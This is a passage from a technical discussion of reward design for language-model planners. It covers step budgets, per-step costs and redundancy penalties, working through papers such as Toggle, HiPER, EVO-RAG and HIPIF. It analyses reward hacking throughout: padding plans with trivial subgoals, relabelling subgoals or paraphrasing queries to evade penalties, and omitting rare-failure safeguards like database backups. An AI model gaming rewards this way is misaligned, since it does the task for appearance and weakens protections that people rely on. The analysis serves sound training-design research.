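A progress reward gives the planner nothing for the subgoal "re-read the user's request", but it usually doesn't discourage it either. Designers can discourage such subgoals more directly in three ways. A step budget sets a hard limit on the number of subgoals, actions or tokens in a rollout. A step cost deducts a fixed amount of reward for each subgoal, action or token. A redundancy penalty deducts reward only when the model repeats itself or stops making progress.

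### Hard limits

With a reward of 1 for success and 0.1 for each completed subgoal, adding six trivial subgoals to the four-fact report raised the expected total from 0.663 to 1.263. A limit of six subgoals reduces the highest expected total to 0.863, but the planner still gains 0.2 by adding two trivial subgoals.

A limit doesn't necessarily teach a model to finish in time, either, as the many truncated rollouts in Zhao and colleagues' video-editing experiment showed.

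A limit that is too low does more damage than padding. Suppose a report needs twelve facts and the planner may write only five subgoals. If each subgoal can cover only one lookup, every rollout fails. The outcome reward then gives no signal, and a count reward favours the five easiest subgoals.

The planner might instead combine lookups, but this has a drawback too, as it can make the plan less likely to succeed. Suppose each lookup succeeds with probability 0.9, and the executor can retry a failed subgoal once after a reliable check. With twelve separate subgoals, the probability that all succeed is 0.886. Combining the lookups into five subgoals of two or three each lowers it to 0.769, because a retry has to repeat every lookup in the subgoal.

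Raising the limit to twelve for every task would fix this, but it would leave eight places for padding in the four-fact report.

### Budgets that depend on the task

The Kimi Team ran into a similar problem with token limits. According to *Kimi K2.5*, models trained under rigid token budgets often fail to use a larger budget later. They cut their reasoning short even on hard problems that need more.

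Their remedy, Toggle, alternates between two training phases, switching after a set number of updates. In the unbudgeted phase, the model can use up to the maximum number of tokens and earns the ordinary reward. In the budgeted phase, a response that exceeds the budget for its problem earns nothing, even if it is correct. The budget applies only to problems the model already solves more often than a set threshold, so the model doesn't learn to save tokens on problems it can't yet solve.

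Each problem has its own budget. The training code sets it once, at the start, to a fixed percentile of the lengths of the model's correct responses to that problem.

The same rule could apply to subgoals. Suppose the planner's first rollouts of the four-fact task include five successes, with 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9 subgoals. A budget set at the median would be 5. A successful plan with 9 subgoals would then earn nothing in the budgeted phase and full reward in the other phase. A planner that gave each lookup its own subgoal would need at least 12 subgoals to succeed at the twelve-fact task, so the budget for that task would be at least 12.

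However, if all the first successful plans contained padding, the budget would allow for it. The rule also gives the planner no incentive to shorten a plan that is already within its budget.

The Kimi Team tested Toggle on their earlier model, K2 Thinking. Toggle shortened output by 25–30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated verification and mechanical calculation became much less common. Output was also shorter on general-knowledge and science questions when the model had trained only on mathematics and programming. These results compare the model with and without Toggle, so they don't show how much the alternation contributed beyond the budgets themselves. They also measure reasoning tokens rather than subgoals.

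### Charging for each subgoal

A cost for each subgoal can eliminate the incentive to pad. Under the padding condition, a subgoal that always completes and does no harm raises the total reward only if the reward for completing it, λ, exceeds its cost, c. If λ is 0.1, a cost of 0.05 halves the gain from each trivial subgoal, while a cost of 0.11 turns it into a small loss.

Setting the cost equal to the payment has a side effect. The planner then receives

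S + λ × (completed subgoals) − λ × (all subgoals) = S − λ × (failed subgoals)

where S is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Trivial subgoals no longer matter, but the planner now loses reward for attempting anything that might fail.

On the four-fact report with λ at 0.1, the straightforward plan scores 0.263, and omitting one of the lookups with a 0.7 chance of success lowers this to −0.06. If that lookup had only a 5% chance of success, the full plan would score −0.13, so omitting the lookup would be an improvement. A plan consisting only of "re-read the user's request" would score 0, more than either. A designer who needs a step cost to cancel an equal per-step reward would do better to remove both.

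A step cost can still be useful when the planner earns reward only for the outcome, because even a tiny cost means that harmless padding lowers the total reward. But it can also remove useful subgoals. In the running example, adding a reliable check with one retry after a lookup that succeeds with probability 0.7 raises the chance of success from 0.353 to 0.459. This gain of 0.106 is well above a step cost of 0.02. On a task that succeeds only 2% of the time, the same check would add 0.006, so the planner would earn more reward by leaving it out. A fixed step cost therefore discourages useful work most on hard tasks.

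Normalization makes this worse. In the earlier group of four successful plans with 4, 5, 6 and 9 subgoals, any positive step cost, however small, gives advantages of 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60 if nothing else affects the reward. The designer probably wants this, although the shortest plan may have been lucky to succeed without a check. If all four plans fail, the advantages are the same, so the planner learns to fail with fewer subgoals and, on a hard task, may learn to give up early.

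Applying the step cost only to successful rollouts would prevent this. So would suspending it for tasks with a low success rate, as Toggle does with its budget. Another option is to add an earlier success to the group. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) does this for a web-search model by storing the latest successful rollout of each task and using it to replace one of the new rollouts if they all fail. If the step cost is small, the stored success would then have the highest reward in the group, however many steps it took.

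### An older problem with subgoals that are too short

Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning encountered over-fragmentation long before language-model planners existed. Their standard unit is an option, a skill with its own rules for choosing actions and for when to stop. When one option ends, a higher-level policy picks the next. For a household robot, "go to the sink" could be an option that lasts twenty movements.

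When researchers trained the stopping rules along with everything else, options tended to shrink until each lasted only one action. This happened without any reward for the number of options. If choosing again carries no penalty, stopping can't lower the expected return, because a perfect chooser could always pick the same option again. Stopping can raise the return if another option looks even slightly better. Training therefore does little to keep any option going, and the hierarchy becomes an ordinary agent that makes a new decision at every step.

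In *When Waiting Is Not an Option* (2018), Jean Harb and colleagues added a deliberation cost, a penalty subtracted from the agent's reward each time it switches options. Suppose the current option is worth 0.50 and the best alternative 0.51. The agent would normally switch for the 0.01 gain, but with a penalty of 0.05 it keeps the current option until an alternative is better by more than 0.05. In their Atari experiments, options lasted longer as the penalty increased.

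A planner that rewrites its subgoal every turn could have the same problem. An outcome reward won't prevent very short subgoals if replacing them carries no penalty. A small penalty for each new subgoal is the natural equivalent of the deliberation cost.

### HiPER's penalty for keeping a subgoal

HiPER does the reverse and penalizes the model for continuing with a subgoal. Peng and colleagues deduct a fixed amount each time the model writes KEEP, which retains the current subgoal for another turn, instead of SWITCH, which replaces it. They want to stop the model from keeping one subgoal for an entire rollout.

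The penalty raised the success rate of the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld from 76.6% to 90.9% when set to 0.1, 95.3% at 0.3 and 91.8% at 0.5. The differences among the three penalty values could be chance, but the gain over no penalty is much larger than the usual variation between the paper's training runs.

The KEEP penalty may account for much of HiPER's lead over ordinary PPO. PPO used the same prompt, and so had the same choice between SWITCH and KEEP, but it had no KEEP penalty. It reached 81.3%, and HiPER without the penalty did slightly worse. However, the penalty and the rest of HiPER may work well only in combination.

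The penalty is large enough to distort plans. Success earns 10 in HiPER. In a successful 16-turn rollout with three subgoals, the model switches three times and keeps its subgoal 13 times, which reduces the reward by 3.9 at a penalty of 0.3 per keep. Switching at every turn would avoid the penalty, and the model could do this by restating the old subgoal in different words and labeling it a switch. Adding turns never increases the total reward, so the penalty encourages finer splitting but not longer rollouts.

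The trained model didn't take this to the extreme. It switched subgoals more often early in training, then learned to keep them for several turns. In one example, it kept "find and cool a cup" while it searched three countertops, and switched once it had the cup. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that useful planning can develop from outcome rewards alone. That conclusion is too strong if the runs included the penalty, which the matching 95.3% in the main results suggests they did.

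HiPER also trains the switching decision with its own advantage, which may have helped:

advantage = (q − β) × (value of switching − value of keeping)

Here q is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it kept its subgoal, and β is its probability of switching. If switching is worth 0.2 more than keeping and the model switches a quarter of the time, switching gets an advantage of 0.15 and keeping gets −0.05. A deliberation cost would lower the value of switching, while HiPER's penalty lowers the value of keeping.

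Both corrections can be right, because the two systems started with opposite faults. A developer who penalizes every new subgoal without first measuring how often the planner switches subgoals could make HiPER's original problem worse.

### Counting only the longest branch

When subgoals run in parallel, a designer also has to decide whose steps to count. The Kimi Team limit what they call critical steps:

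critical steps = Σ (planner's steps in the stage + steps of its slowest subagent)

The sum runs over the stages of a rollout. In each stage, the planner either uses a tool itself or launches a group of subagents that work in parallel. The table applies the formula to the four-fact report, with three steps for each lookup and one for each trivial subtask.

| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
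| The planner does all the lookups itself | 12 | 12 |
| Four subagents, one for each lookup | 4 | 13 |
| The same, with six trivial subtasks in the same group | 4 | 19 |
| The same, with the six trivial subtasks in a later group | 6 | 20 |

Parallel lookups save eight critical steps, so the limit encourages the planner to divide the work. The Kimi Team point out that surplus subtasks bring little benefit under this measure. But the surplus subtasks in the third row add six steps of computation and no critical steps, so if the planner also earns a bonus for creating subagents, it can collect that bonus without using more of its limit.

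Padding goes unpenalised only while the padded branch stays shorter than another branch. The measure therefore limits waiting time more than waste. A small additional penalty on total steps would discourage the plan in the third row, but it would also slightly favour doing the lookups one at a time, because launching subagents takes a step.

### Penalties for repeated searches

Penalizing only repetition should do less harm to plans that need many steps. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested such a penalty in EVO-RAG, which trains a model to answer questions through a series of searches. At each step, the model can search, go back, answer or refuse to answer. Training uses seven rewards and penalties, whose weights change within a rollout and between an early "discovery" stage and a later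 "refinement" stage.

One penalty is a step cost, which starts at 0.02 per step and rises to 0.10 at the end of a rollout in the refinement stage. Another penalizes overlap between queries. The training code converts each query into a vector that represents its meaning, finds the most similar earlier query, and deducts their similarity multiplied by a weight that rises from 0.1 to 1.2 over the two stages.

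The table shows results on HotpotQA with an 8-billion-parameter model. Exact match is the share of answers that match the reference answer word for word.

| Rewards and penalties used | Exact match (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without them | 53.1 | 8.2 |
| Backtracking penalty and correct answers | 56.2 | 11.3 |
| The same, with the overlap penalty | 56.9 | 10.1 |
| Bonus for finding documents and overlap penalty | 55.0 | 13.4 |
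| Backtracking penalty and step cost | 55.4 | 9.0 |
| All seven | 57.6 | 10.4 |

Adding the overlap penalty cut the average by 1.2 steps without reducing accuracy, which is what a redundancy penalty should do. Adding the step cost shortened searches further, but accuracy was lower. That combination also left out the reward for correct answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step cost. When Ji and colleagues doubled the step cost from half its final size, they shortened searches by 1.1 steps and lowered exact match by 0.3 percentage points.

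The paper's efficiency claims need some care. The full method took more steps than the baseline, 10.4 against 8.2. The text describes a fall from 11.5 to 9.8 steps when the weights change within each rollout, but neither number appears in the table it cites.

The longest searches came from combining the overlap penalty with a bonus for finding documents. This is apparently because a search earns the bonus whenever it returns a document the question needs, even one the model has already found. With the paper's weights for the start of a discovery rollout, repeating a successful query would earn 2.0 for the document and lose only 0.12 in overlap and step penalties. By the end of a refinement rollout, the same repetition would earn 0.5 and lose 1.7, including a further penalty for late redundant searches. The penalties therefore outweigh the bonus only later in the rollout. Rewarding only new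 documents, as StepSearch does, would remove the incentive to repeat successful queries.

The penalty for late searches, by contrast, is too broad. It applies in full if a query has any positive similarity to an earlier one. Two necessary queries about the same person would nearly always meet that condition, so the rule penalizes most late searches whether or not they repeat anything.

### Judging whether a call is redundant

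Singh and colleagues start from a failure that can occur without per-step rewards. When a model is rewarded only for correct answers and valid formatting, its tool use can climb sharply during training until it makes the same call over and over. They call this reward hacking and cite earlier work that observed it. However, the training reward falls at the same time, so this looks more like unstable training than a planner that has found a way to earn more reward.

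This matters for diagnosis. Removing a per-step reward won't cure repetition that arises without one, while a redundancy penalty might.

Their reward uses another model, GPT-4.1, to label every search. A search is unique if it looks for new information about people, things or facts that earlier searches didn't cover. It is redundant if the query closely resembles an earlier one and the results overlap. The labels affect the part of the reward that depends on the answer. This is meant to control how much the searching model explores and verifies. The finished system can make more than 20 tool calls when a question needs them.

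Comparing results as well as wording makes the redundancy label harder to evade, because paraphrasing a query doesn't help if it returns the same pages. It also means that a similar query need not be labelled redundant if it returns different pages. However, a large model has to judge every call in every training rollout, and it can make mistakes that the trained model learns to exploit.

### How soon and how much to penalize

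HIPIF, by Diao and colleagues, uses a simpler rule. It deducts 0.1 when the same action produces the same observation for the third time within one subgoal, while success earns 10. The count restarts with each new subgoal because an action that has become pointless at one stage of a task may be necessary at another.

Experiments on ALFWorld compared this rule, which applies the penalty from the second repeat, with no repetition penalty and with a stricter version that penalized the first repeat. Performance fluctuated more late in training under the stricter version. This makes sense, since one repeat may be a reasonable second look.

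They also varied the size of the penalty. A value of 0.2 helped early on but led to fluctuations later, 0.05 did slightly worse overall, and 0.1 gave the best balance. These findings are from training curves on a single benchmark, and the size may have mattered less than they suggest. If every rollout in a group succeeds, scaling all the penalties equally has no effect after normalization. In a group where half of the steps belong to successful rollouts, the standard deviation is about 5, so a penalty of 0.1 lowers a step's advantage by only 0.02, and a penalty of 0.2 by 0.04. The differences could reflect ordinary variation between runs, unless some of the penalties stayed fixed while the others changed.

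There is better evidence for HIPIF's penalties as a group. Without any of them, the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 96.1% to 90.3%, and its average rollout grew from 16.5 steps to 20.7. Results on two other benchmarks moved in the same direction. The group includes penalties for badly formatted output and for subgoals that name absent objects, so the benefit of penalizing repetition alone is unknown.

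Because the rule's count restarts with each subgoal, a model stuck in a loop could avoid the penalty by declaring its subgoal complete after two attempts and writing a similar one. The repetition would then appear as over-fragmentation. HIPIF also penalizes subgoals that end in an obvious failure, but only in rollouts that eventually succeed.

### Padding that doesn't repeat itself

Cheng and colleagues found that checking for similar wording encourages paraphrasing. Comparing meanings, as EVO-RAG does, is more robust, but not completely. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a version with fixed weights kept rewording a question about a spacecraft's launch pad and took six steps to answer, while the version with changing weights took two. Three chosen examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a model can keep paraphrasing despite a penalty for overlap.

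A redundancy penalty based on similarity of meaning can also penalize steps the plan needs. "Find the city's population in 2010" and "find the city's population in 2020" are similar queries, but a report on population growth needs both. Comparing the executor's results from each query would distinguish them.

A more basic weakness of repetition penalties for planners is that padding needn't repeat anything. "Re-read the user's request", "note today's date" and "choose a title" are three different subgoals with different results. None would trigger a repetition penalty, and none is needed for the four-fact report. Only a penalty on every step or a test of progress would discourage such a list.

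### Work that moves into longer subgoals

A planner can get around a limit on the number of subgoals, or a penalty for each one, by putting more of the task into each subgoal, much as Cheng and colleagues' model merged its solution into one long step. To prevent this, HiPER's prompt tells the model that a subgoal should take a few actions and must not be the whole task, but the model can still break this rule if doing so earns more reward.

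Penalizing the executor's actions is safer than penalizing subgoals. With a penalty of 0.01 per subgoal, combining the four lookups into one subgoal reduces the total penalty by 0.03. With a penalty of 0.01 per action, neither combining the lookups nor splitting them into 12 subgoals changes the total, because the executor still needs 12 actions. Six trivial subgoals with one action each would add 0.06, however the planner named or grouped them.

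A penalty on actions has its own weakness, because it can depend on luck. The same plan looks efficient if the executor finds a cup in the first cabinet and wasteful if it has to open four. Averaging over a group of eight rollouts may not remove this effect.

### Checks that look redundant

The most serious objection to all these measures is that they can suppress useful verification, which often repeats an earlier action on purpose. Suppose a coding agent runs the same test after each of three attempted repairs and gets the same failure message each time. If the agent is still working on one subgoal, HIPIF's rule would penalize the third run, although each run tested a different repair. Counting repeats only when nothing has changed since the last run would avoid this.

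The Toggle results suggest that much repeated verification is wasteful, since the model did less of it with almost no loss of performance. But those results come from written reasoning, where rechecking a calculation rarely brings new information. An executor that acts on files or websites can learn something by checking again, because the first action may have failed without a visible error.

Checks against rare failures are the hardest to protect. In the earlier example, a backup before a risky database change matters once in 500 runs. Even if the outcome reward counts lost data, the backup adds only 0.002 to the expected reward, so the planner gains by omitting it whenever the step cost is above 0.002. If the outcome reward ignores lost data, any step cost has this effect. A designer could exempt such steps from the step cost, but the exemption doesn't reward the planner for including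 them. It is more reliable to have the software around the planner make the backup, so that the backup doesn't depend on what the planner learned to write.
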